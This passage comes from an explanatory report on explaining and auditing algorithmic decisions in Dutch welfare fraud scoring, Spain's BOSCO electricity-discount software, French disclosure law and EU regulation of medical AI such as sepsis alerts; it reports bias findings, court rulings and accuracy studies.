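The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by that June 42,000 people had come forward as victims. The model can account for only some of the accusations. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 7,200 in six years, and not all of those parents were innocent. Officials also searched their databases by nationality, and in 2014 they looked up everyone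 with Ghanaian citizenship who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. Much of the damage came from the harsh repayment rules, which would have ruined families no matter how the office selected them.

The 2021 fine was €2.75 million and covered three uses of nationality: storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, scoring applications, and searching for organised fraud. The data protection authority found all three unnecessary, and the last two discriminatory. For the risk model, it said the tax authority could have used an indicator combining nationality with residence status, which would have been a better guide to whether a person was entitled to the benefit. The minister accepted the findings. In April 2022 the tax authority was fined another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list contained 270,000 people, according to the Associated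 Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

The authority imposed the 2021 fine for unlawful and unfair use of data, not for a failure to explain. It had begun its investigation after a tip in April 2017 and reported in July 2020. An explanation would probably have exposed the citizenship indicator much sooner, since a parent who read that her score was higher because she was not Dutch could have seen the problem without an expert.

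### Rotterdam: 315 facts and 500 trees

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients a year on average. Some had to show bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others.

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 information requests to authorities in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam provided both the code and the finished model. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the model as a gradient boosting machine, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree used up to nine questions about a person, and the model combined the answers from all 500 trees into a score between 0 and 1. The model's 315 inputs included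 age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

The journalists had the model on their own computer, so they could run experiments. They made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They counted a score as high-risk if it was high enough to fall in the top 10% of scores in the original data.

| What they compared | Result |
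|---|---|
| Women and men, all else equal | Women were 1.25 times as likely to get a high-risk score |
| Poor and good Dutch, all else equal | People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | Migrant mothers were more than five times as likely |

An explanation to one recipient could not have shown these results. She might have learned that her own score would be lower if she were a man, but not how often being a woman put others over the limit. The effect of language could have been even harder to see, because about 20 of the inputs measured it in some way. If an explanation divided the effect among them, each share could be too small to appear in a letter listing the main reasons. The full effect appeared only when the journalists changed the language inputs together.

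They also found too few young people in the training data, which the city had refused to release but accidentally left in the code of a web page. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have contained about 880. Age was the most important input, and being young raised the score. A 25-year-old could therefore have received an accurate explanation, "your age raised your score", without learning that the training data included very few people her age.

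The code also contained a test for whether the model selected too many people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status. The city told the journalists that it had never used this test. It said that similar internal checks later revealed bias it could not remove, and it stopped using the model in 2021.

Even with this access, the journalists did not have the results of investigations for individual people, so they couldn't tell whether women scored higher because they broke the rules more often or because the model was wrong about them more often. In the city's overall evaluation, which they did see, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks had found some breach in about 21% of recipients. If the model raised that to about 32%, about two out of three investigations would still have found nothing.

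### Amsterdam's Smart Check: a model people could read

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019. It was meant to take over the screening of new welfare applications from caseworkers, and to send fewer people for investigation while finding more real errors. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which needs no separate explanation method. Rudin recommends this kind of model for high-stakes decisions.

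Such a model learns a separate curve for each input. The height of the curve shows how much a given value raises or lowers the risk. To score an applicant, the computer reads one number off each curve and adds them to a starting value:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is the starting value, x₁ to x₁₅ are the applicant's 15 facts, and f₁ to f₁₅ are the curves. The computer then converts the total, z, into a probability with the same formula as Austria's model. A logistic regression gives each numerical input a straight line unless its designers specify something else. An explainable boosting machine fits a curve to the data instead, so the curve can rise, level off and fall again.

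Training starts with flat curves. The computer fits a very small tree to one input, adds a fraction of the result to that input's curve and moves on to the next input, repeating this cycle thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one input, the curves stay separate. Rotterdam's trees could combine several inputs, so the effect of each depended on the others. The method can also include terms for selected pairs of inputs, which people can read from a grid.

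An invented applicant shows the result, with only three inputs for simplicity:

| Fact | Amount added |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.20 |
| Assets of €3,000 | +0.15 |
| Three addresses on file | +0.45 |
| Earlier welfare benefits | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **0.35** |

Her risk is about 59%. Smart Check flagged applications above 56%, so it would send hers for investigation. If two addresses added only 0.25, her risk would be about 54% and Smart Check would not flag her application. This explanation is complete, and the amounts don't depend on the order in which someone adds the facts, unlike with Shapley values for a complex model.

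#### Design and first results

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The 15 inputs included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. The city had considered using age until it met objections from its Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients. The council then rejected the whole project in March 2022, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the algorithm was out of proportion to the problem.

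When the city tested the model on recent applications, it found a bias against foreigners. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
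| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 40% | 33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. If the groups really differ in how many applications need investigating, no correction can make all these measures equal. The city chose to equalise the second, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

The city did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases where a non-Western applicant had needed investigation and more weight to cases where a non-Western applicant had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups, though the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

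#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. It probably flagged too many people partly because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A higher cutoff could have corrected that, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

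According to a more favourable account on a project page at openresearch.amsterdam, a site linked to the city, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and the test for bias was inconclusive. This conflicts with the journalists' account of performance but is partly compatible with their account of bias, because 1,600 applications contain few wrong flags for any one group and chance could explain some of the differences. The journalists' version is more convincing because they analysed pilot results that the city had supplied, broken down by group.

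The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. One of the data scientists complained that this was "a bit like no decision". He had a point, but the city could stop using an unproven model much more easily than it could stop screening applications.

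### Which faults an explanation would have revealed

Smart Check is the most useful of these cases for judging what explanations can do, because the city had removed the usual obstacles to understanding a model. Anyone with the model could read all 15 curves, and none of them was for sex or nationality. The bias came from how the inputs were distributed across groups and how often the resulting flags were wrong. To find it, the city had to compare the model's flags with the results of investigations separately for each group, which required knowing applicants' sex and nationality even though the model did not use them.

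| Fault | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|
| The tax authority counted foreign citizenship against parents | An explanation to one parent that listed everything that raised her score |
| It reclaimed a family's benefits over a missing signature | An explanation of the official's decision, even without one of the score |
| Rotterdam's model penalised poor Dutch through many small inputs | Running the model on many people's data |
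| Rotterdam's data contained almost no young people | The training data |
| Smart Check wrongly flagged women more often | Results of investigations, broken down by sex |
| People did not know that SyRI had produced a report on them | A notice to each of them |

The faults in the first two rows did enormous harm and would have been easy to explain, which is a strong argument for individual explanations, even though they would have missed most of what was wrong in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. An audit can miss errors in individual files. It can show that a model treats women and men equally even when one woman's file contains somebody else's debts, and she is the person most likely to notice that error.

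Privacy law makes audits harder. Amsterdam could not legally give the journalists individual applicants' data, but it partly solved the problem by running tests they designed and returning only totals. The journalists had to trust the city, which could have sent false figures and could not fully reproduce some of its own results. An official auditor with direct access to the data would not have to rely on the city in this way.

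### What people can learn from the public register

The Netherlands also has a national Algorithm Register, in which public bodies describe their systems. The entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists the kinds of data the model used and describes how one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the final decision. An applicant could learn from it that the city had used data about her home, assets, income and earlier benefits.

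The entry is much less useful for judging the model. The city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after abandoning the project, and marked the system as out of use. But the entry still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and fairer to almost all sensitive groups, and it omits the results of the pilot. A register could help outsiders much more if public bodies had to add error rates for each group and the reason for withdrawing a system.

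Amsterdam still uses algorithms to process requests for financial help. Since July 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, software has selected the requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, and an employee makes the final decision. An applicant whom the tool wrongly leaves out may need to know why, even though selecting people to receive help is less dangerous than selecting suspects. The Commission's draft guidelines do not count tax remission among the benefits that make a system high-risk, so the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act.

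## Spain and France: public access to the rules behind government software

The GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act entitle a person affected by a decision to an explanation. Spain and France also let people who are not affected ask the state for the rules in its software. A journalist can use those rules to look for a mistake that affects thousands of people, most of whom will never complain.

### BOSCO: a program that applies the law

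Vulnerable households in Spain can get a discount on their electricity bills. Most qualify by having an income below a limit, but some groups, such as large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever they earn. In November 2017 the energy ministry introduced a program called BOSCO to check applications. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the dispute over its code, describes how it works:

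1. The applicant sends her form and documents to an electricity company.
2. The company enters her details in BOSCO, which is connected to tax and social security records.
3. BOSCO reports that she meets the requirements, that she does not, or that it could not check.
4. The company must follow this result and passes it on to her.

If BOSCO finds that an applicant does not qualify, it gives no reason. This protects the applicant's privacy, since an electricity company does not need to know her income, but she had no other way to find out the reason.

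BOSCO's code is meant to translate published regulations into instructions for a computer, and it makes no predictions. It was therefore hard to understand mainly because the ministry kept the code secret, not because it was complex.

Rejected applicants began contacting Civio, a foundation in Madrid that monitors public bodies. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) describes a retired widow who applied on the basis of her income. She was entitled to the discount even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio also found that the program prompted large families for a consent the regulations did not require.

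The number of people affected by such errors is unclear, because many who qualified but were not approved may never have applied. According to FSFE, nearly 1.5 million recipients were approved after everyone had to register again by the end of 2018, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) gives 1.1 million out of 5.5 million potential recipients, and attributes the gap to the complicated procedure and the lack of information about rejections as well as the software.

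### Seven years of refusals

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and anything else that would show how it worked. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to hand over everything except the source code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property law.

Civio received one document describing what the program did and how, and another listing the situations an applicant could be in and how the program should respond to each. A court in Madrid decided in December 2021 that these documents were enough. It added that the law, not the software, determined whether a refusal was valid, and that anyone refused could appeal.

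The National Court agreed in April 2024. It relied heavily on a government report warning that attackers could search the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach data on applicants' disabilities or experience of gender-based violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) notes that the report also warned that attackers might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

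### Why the Supreme Court ordered disclosure

On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned both rulings and ordered the state to give Civio the code.

**Intellectual property.** Civio had argued that BOSCO was in effect a legal rule, and that copyright does not cover legal rules. The Court disagreed and treated BOSCO as a computer program protected by copyright. But Spain's transparency law lets a protected interest block access only where this is justified and proportionate in the particular case. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, and that purpose carries little weight when the state itself writes a program to meet a legal duty and does not sell it. The Court of Justice had required similar case-by-case balancing for trade secrets under the GDPR, where the secret usually belongs to a company with competitors.

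**Security.** The Supreme Court could not reopen the finding that disclosure carried risks, so it asked what followed from it:

1. The government's own experts said that revealing source code makes the weaknesses of any program more serious.
2. If that were enough to refuse access, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program.
3. The law requires a balance in each case, and the National Court had not attempted one.
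4. So a general risk cannot justify a refusal by itself.

The Court added that publishing code can improve security, because officials take more care and outsiders find faults earlier. Spain had already done so with its Covid contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code also contains no applicants' data.

The argument rules out a blanket refusal, but the risk to BOSCO was partly specific because the program is connected to sensitive records. The Court addressed this only briefly, saying that the risks were poorly described and confined to a narrow task. Civio had offered a way around the problem by asking, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that makes the decision. Because the Court granted full access, it did not have to consider whether that part would have been enough.

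The Spanish constitution gives people the right to access public records. The Court thought this right especially important when software decides on social benefits, because the reasons for an automated decision are in the code and one error is repeated in every similar case. It also noted that no independent authority checked such programs.

It therefore rejected the view that a description of BOSCO was enough. To see why, suppose a program contains two correct rules: refuse anyone above the income limit, and accept any pensioner on the minimum pension. If the program applies the income rule first and then stops, it wrongly refuses minimum-pension recipients whose income is above the limit. A document listing both rules would look right, because only the code shows their order. A test could expose the fault, but only if somebody thought to try such a pensioner.

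The Court said that transparency may "on occasion" require source code, so the ruling does not open every government program. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) summarises the judgment as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights, which is fair if transparency is not taken to always mean releasing code. The case for disclosure was also helped by the fact that BOSCO applies published criteria. Knowing that the program accepts large families does not help a claimant cheat, whereas the Dutch state feared that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators in its SyRI fraud model.

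### What Spain has released

Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* provides the two documents from 2019 and papers from the court case. Civio's *Management Report 2025* says the government had still not delivered the code at the end of that year, and lists enforcing the ruling among the foundation's aims for 2026. The delay is not unusual in Spain. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government bodies had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level.

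The code might remain unpublished even after Civio receives it. The Supreme Court suggested that the state could protect its copyright by attaching conditions, such as a ban on passing the code on or a duty of confidentiality. Civio could then check BOSCO, but outside researchers would be unable to verify its conclusions against the code.

Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that by August 2026 the foundation was preparing requests for other programs, including some in social security and public employment services. It planned to record agencies' arguments against the requests and to choose two or three cases to take to court.

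### The French duty to disclose

France's Digital Republic Law of 2016 treats source code as a government document that people can request in certain circumstances, but FSFE notes that French courts have sometimes blocked access since then.

The same law created a separate right for a person who receives an individual decision based on an algorithm. The decision must state that an algorithm played a part. If the person asks, the code governing relations between the public and the administration requires the authority to tell them, in an intelligible form:

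- how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters and, where there are any, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations that the algorithm carried out

Suppose a French public agency gives hardship grants to students who are likely to drop out. Its model gives three points to a student who works long hours and four to one who lives away from home, and the agency pays anyone with at least six. A student with both gets seven points and a grant. If she asks, the agency must tell her how many points each fact earned, where it got each fact, and how it added the points. The Dun and Bradstreet ruling does not clearly entitle people to weights like these. The French duty also applies when an official makes the final decision, since the first item on the list is how much the algorithm contributed.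 However, the duty does not cover secrets protected by law.

### When a model changes its own rules

In 2018 France adapted its data protection law to the GDPR and allowed public authorities to make more decisions by algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld this in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018 because of the safeguards attached. The authority must tell people about the algorithm, must not use sensitive data, and must not rely on the algorithm alone when it hears an appeal. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. The GDPR is less strict and requires case-by-case balancing instead.

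The controller must also keep enough control over the algorithm, and any changes to it, to explain in detail and intelligibly how it was applied to the person. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision.

This does not rule out machine learning as such. Say the grant agency retrains its model in March on newer data, and the weights fall to two and three. A student with the same circumstances now gets five points and no grant. Whether the agency may let the model decide alone depends on how the change came about:

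| How the model changes | May it decide alone? |
|---|---|
| The agency trains it once and leaves it fixed | Yes, if the agency can explain each result |
| The agency retrains it, and staff examine and approve the new weights before use | Yes, on the same condition |
| It retrains itself every night and applies the new weights at once | No |

The middle row is the difficult one because the decision does not say what validation involves. An agency might check only that the new version predicts as well as the old one. That would show the model still works, but staff might not know why students like this one now lose their grants. Since the Council derived the ban from the duty to explain, validation should mean that somebody understands what has changed.

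On that reading, a fixed model can also fail the French standard. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees did not change while in use, but officials would have struggled to explain in detail how the trees treated one person. A post-hoc method might not meet the standard either if its explanation depends on a reference person whom the agency chose. The agency must also keep every version of the model it has used, because a student refused in March needs an explanation of the March weights even if she asks in June.

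### The family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a model to choose which recipients to check. It gives each household a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score makes a check more likely. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions, but CNAF did not give it the version then in use. In 2023 the group published an analysis of the older code, which found that a low income, unemployment and living in a poor district all raised the score. The group could also use the model's weights to calculate scores for typical families, as anyone can with Austria's jobseeker equation.

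In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argued that it discriminates against people in poverty and uses far more personal data than its purpose justifies. CNAF responded that the model is used to find incorrect payments, not fraud, and that staff carry out the checks. The case was still undecided at the end of 2024.

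The defence about staff raises the same problem as the caseworker's ranking in the SCHUFA discussion. An inspector may examine a family's file carefully, but the score has already determined whose file she opens. The defence also affects the French disclosure duty, which applies to individual decisions. If selection for a check does not count as an individual decision, the duty gives a family no right to learn the score's weights, and a request for the source code becomes more important.

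### Who can ask, and what they can do with the answer

| Route | Who may ask | Must the request concern personal data? | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's transparency law | Anyone, without giving a reason | No | Documents about the program and, in some cases, its code |
| French access to documents | Anyone | No | Source code, subject to protected secrets and security |
| French duty to explain a decision | The person the decision concerns | No | Data, parameters, weights and operations in that case |
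| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The data subject | Yes | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |

The first three routes apply only to public bodies, so they would not help a customer refused by a bank. Article 15(1)(h) also covers companies, but usually only for solely automated decisions. Spain's data protection authority found that BOSCO meets that condition when it classified the software's results as automated decisions under Article 22 in November 2024. The Tribunal Supremo cited this classification and observed that the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision is not the same as a duty to hand over source code.

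Most people could not use the code themselves and depend on somebody who can turn it into something usable. Civio did this with a table of risk factors that Spanish prisons have used since 1993 to help decide on temporary release. It analysed 250 court decisions and built a simulator that shows how the table works. With a similar tool based on BOSCO's code, a widow could check whether the program treats people like her correctly, but not whether the tax records it used were right. To check those, she would still need her own data, which she can request under the GDPR.

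## Hospital prediction tools: who is owed an explanation, and whether it helps

Anyone with the code of Spain's electricity program could check it against published rules. No such rules exist for software that predicts sepsis, so judging it requires knowing what later happened to the patients.

Suppose a company sells a hospital a sepsis alert that scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results. It alerts a doctor to a man recovering from surgery, whose score of 7 is above the hospital's threshold of 6. The doctor examines him and starts antibiotics, which cause a severe allergic reaction. Tests later show that he never had sepsis. A woman in the next room develops sepsis, but her score stays low and the doctor starts her treatment hours late. The man wants to know why the software flagged him, while the woman doesn't know that the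 hospital uses it.

### How the alert becomes a medical device

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, or MDR, covers software as well as equipment such as syringes and scanners. Whether a product is covered depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists diagnosing, monitoring and predicting disease among the medical purposes. The sepsis alert clearly has such a purpose, unlike a program that only stores records.

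The MDR sorts devices into four classes by risk. Rule 11 in its Annex VIII deals with software:

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or an operation | IIb |
| The same, if they could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| Monitoring bodily processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs if a change could mean immediate danger |
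| Anything else | I |

Untreated sepsis can kill, so on a literal reading the alert belongs in class III. Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, the class also depends on how far the software steers the doctor. For a critical illness, the guidance suggests class III for software that makes the diagnosis, IIb for software that drives the doctor's next steps and IIa for software that only informs them. This gives manufacturers a reason to describe their alerts as merely informative.

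For the AI Act, whether the device is above class I matters more than its exact class. An independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must assess any device in class IIa or higher before the manufacturer can sell it.

### From device to high-risk AI system

The sepsis alert is also high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act because it needs this outside assessment. Reed Smith (2026) confirms that medical devices remain in the high-risk regime after this year's amendments and have until 2 August 2028 to comply.

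Two kinds of sepsis alert are probably not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. One is a simple rule written by people, such as "warn if the patient is breathing fast and has low blood pressure", which is a medical device but not an AI system. The other is a model that a hospital builds for its own patients. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets hospitals make devices for their own use under certain conditions without a notified body, so Article 6(1) appears not to cover such a model. This is odd, because a hospital's data scientists may have tested their model less thoroughly than a company would have.

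In the instructions that Article 13 requires, the company selling the commercial alert should give the share of sepsis cases the alert detects and describe the patients in whom it measured this. It should also warn the hospital if the alert works badly after surgery, when many patients have a fast pulse without having sepsis. Under Article 14, the company must design the alert so that the doctor can interpret a score of 7 and can disregard it.

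Neither article clearly requires a reason for each alert, so a hospital could receive excellent statistics and still be unable to explain the man's score to him.

### Where the patient drops out

The right to an explanation in Article 86, the notice duty in Article 26(11) and the impact assessment in Article 27 apply only to systems listed in Annex III, which does not list medical devices as such.

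Annex III does list some uses in health care. Point 5(d) includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and systems that decide which emergency calls get an ambulance first. Point 5(a) covers public benefits and services, expressly including health care, so it would apply to a public insurer's tool for deciding who qualifies for home nursing.

| | Sepsis alert on a ward | Emergency triage tool |
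|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | It is a device that needs outside assessment | Annex III lists it, and it may also be such a device |
| Instructions and oversight measures for the hospital | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the patient | No | Yes |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No | Yes, in hospitals that provide public services |
| Explanation on request | No | Yes |

The right to an explanation can cover one use of a product but not another. If the emergency department uses the same sepsis score to decide who sees a doctor first, that looks like triage, so a patient who waited too long could ask for an explanation, but a patient on a ward upstairs could not. The company's stated purpose also matters, and the company could leave triage out of its instructions.

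There is a reasonable defence of this line, but it assumes that doctors know what their patients need to know. Triage and eligibility tools ration care, much as a welfare office rations benefits, and the person who loses out may never speak to anyone who can explain why. A ward patient has a doctor, who must already explain the treatment. However, a doctor who saw only the number 7 can describe the examination that followed but not why the software sent her to this bed instead of the woman's.

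### What the patient can claim when the doctor follows the alert

The GDPR could require an explanation, but only if the prediction tool's alert itself counts as a solely automated decision. After the SCHUFA ruling, that depends on whether doctors draw strongly on the tool's score or judge each case themselves.

If doctors do draw strongly on the alert, the hospital's usual legal basis for using health data is no longer enough. Article 9(2)(h) normally lets hospitals use this data without consent for diagnosis and treatment, but Article 22(4) does not allow automated decisions on that basis. A hospital could therefore be using the data lawfully until its doctors began to follow the alert automatically, when the same use would become unlawful without explicit consent or a special law.

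Hospitals thus have a strong incentive to show that doctors exercise their own judgment. If they succeed, the man loses his claim to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). He still has other rights:

- **His data.** The score is information about him, so he can ask for it along with the measurements behind it. The Court of Justice ruled in October 2023, in *FT v DW*, that patients can get a first copy of their medical records free and without giving a reason.
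- **Correction.** If a nurse typed another patient's blood pressure into his file, the hospital must correct it.
- **The doctor's reasons.** National law generally requires doctors to inform patients about treatment and get their consent, with exceptions for emergencies. The doctor can say that he had a fever and a fast pulse, which may be all he wants to know.
- **Compensation.** The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a patient makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

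The last right may be the most useful to the woman. She received no alert, so there is none to explain, and she would struggle to identify any decision about her. To show that the software was defective, she needs to know how often it misses patients like her, and a court could order the company to hand over those figures.

### The proposal to revise the device rules

The European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR on 16 December 2025 that would change this picture in two ways.

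The first change would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* explains that the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems would then no longer apply to devices. The Commission would instead have to take those requirements into account when adopting detailed rules under device law. Until it did, nothing would replace Articles 13 and 14, so the hospital would have to rely on the information device law already requires.

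Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to a similar amendment in the European Parliament because devices would keep the label "high-risk" without any meaningful high-risk duties. Moving devices to Section B might also affect triage, because Article 86 is not among the few articles that apply to products in that section. On a literal reading, patients could lose the right to an explanation of decisions based on a triage tool that is also a medical device, even though Annex III lists triage tools.

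Lawmakers rejected the move when they agreed the AI Act amendments in May 2026, so devices stayed in Section A. As a compromise, the Commission can limit duties that duplicate device law. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), it can do this only where device law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and it must specify the limits by 2 August 2027.

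MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, said that Parliament had wanted to put the AI requirements into device law but that the Council's position had prevailed. It said the MDR revision was critical to addressing its remaining concerns. Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, though the warning may still be right. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

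The second change concerns rule 11. Under the Commission's wording, software for diagnosis or treatment would generally start in class I and move up only in listed situations. A class I device needs no notified body, so it would not be high-risk under Article 6(1) even if devices stayed in Section A. Lawyers disagree about how much software would move down:

| Source | Expected effect |
|---|---|
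| Covington's *European Commission announces long awaited proposal to simplify EU medical device regulations* (2025) | More software could fall into class I, which could narrow the AI Act's reach |
| Gleiss Lutz | The wording is so broad that even software for "non-serious situations" could end up in class IIa |
| Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* | Almost all medical software stays in class IIa or above |

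The sepsis alert would very probably stay in a higher class. According to Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026), the proposal would keep software in a higher class if a wrong output could directly cause death or irreversible harm. The change matters more for tools with slower effects, such as one that advises whether a skin rash needs a specialist. Patients may also use these tools at home, with no doctor to explain the result.

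### What an accuracy study revealed about the Epic sepsis model

The sepsis alert model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of patient record software, shows what hospitals can learn from performance figures. Hundreds of hospitals used it. The model was a logistic regression, like Austria's jobseeker model, and was hard to examine mainly because Epic kept it secret.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

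| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the flagged patients who did. Only 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, were flagged but had not received antibiotics in time.

The researchers also calculated how often the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic reported between 76% and 83% on the same measure.

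An explanation of the man's alert might have accurately attributed his score of 7 to a fast pulse and a high white blood cell count, but he would not have learned from it that seven out of eight such alerts were false. The 1,709 patients the tool missed would have had no alert to ask about.

However, a different kind of explanation, a list of the model's inputs, would have helped. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that one input was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect infection, so the model's predictions were partly based on what doctors already suspected. Anyone who saw the list could have spotted this without patient data.

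*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) later measured how much the model's accuracy depended on which scores were counted. On Michigan records of about 77,000 adults, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when every score during the stay was included. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly chance with only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A hospital that received just the first figure would have thought it was buying a very good model. So accuracy figures also need an explanation, at least of when and on whom they were measured.

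Epic overhauled the model in 2022. According to STAT, the new version uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relies less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommends that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures describe the old version, so they are poor evidence about the new one, whose performance may differ from one hospital to the next.

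Even the old version may have helped patients in the right setting. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 patients in a Cleveland hospital's emergency department. For about half of the patients, doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. The trial tested the score and the staff's response to it together, so the pharmacists may account for much of the difference. A hospital considering such an alert needs to know about both kinds of study.

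### Whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people to notice when a system is wrong, and explanations seem an obvious way to help them. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help, with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each participant reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

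For some patients, the participants also saw a model's prediction. Some predictions came from a sound model and others from deliberately biased ones, including one that overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see an explanation with each prediction, a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

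| What participants saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 73.0% |
| Sound model | 2.9 points higher |
| Sound model with heat map | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with heat map | 9.1 points lower |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models (the figures are rounded), and chance could explain that difference. The true benefit could plausibly have been as large as seven points, so the study does not show that heat maps are useless. But even a seven-point benefit would have left participants worse off than with no model.

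The participants worked online, without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask. They may have been less careful than they would be on a ward, though a doctor on a night shift may have less time than someone answering a survey.

#### Other explanations, other tasks

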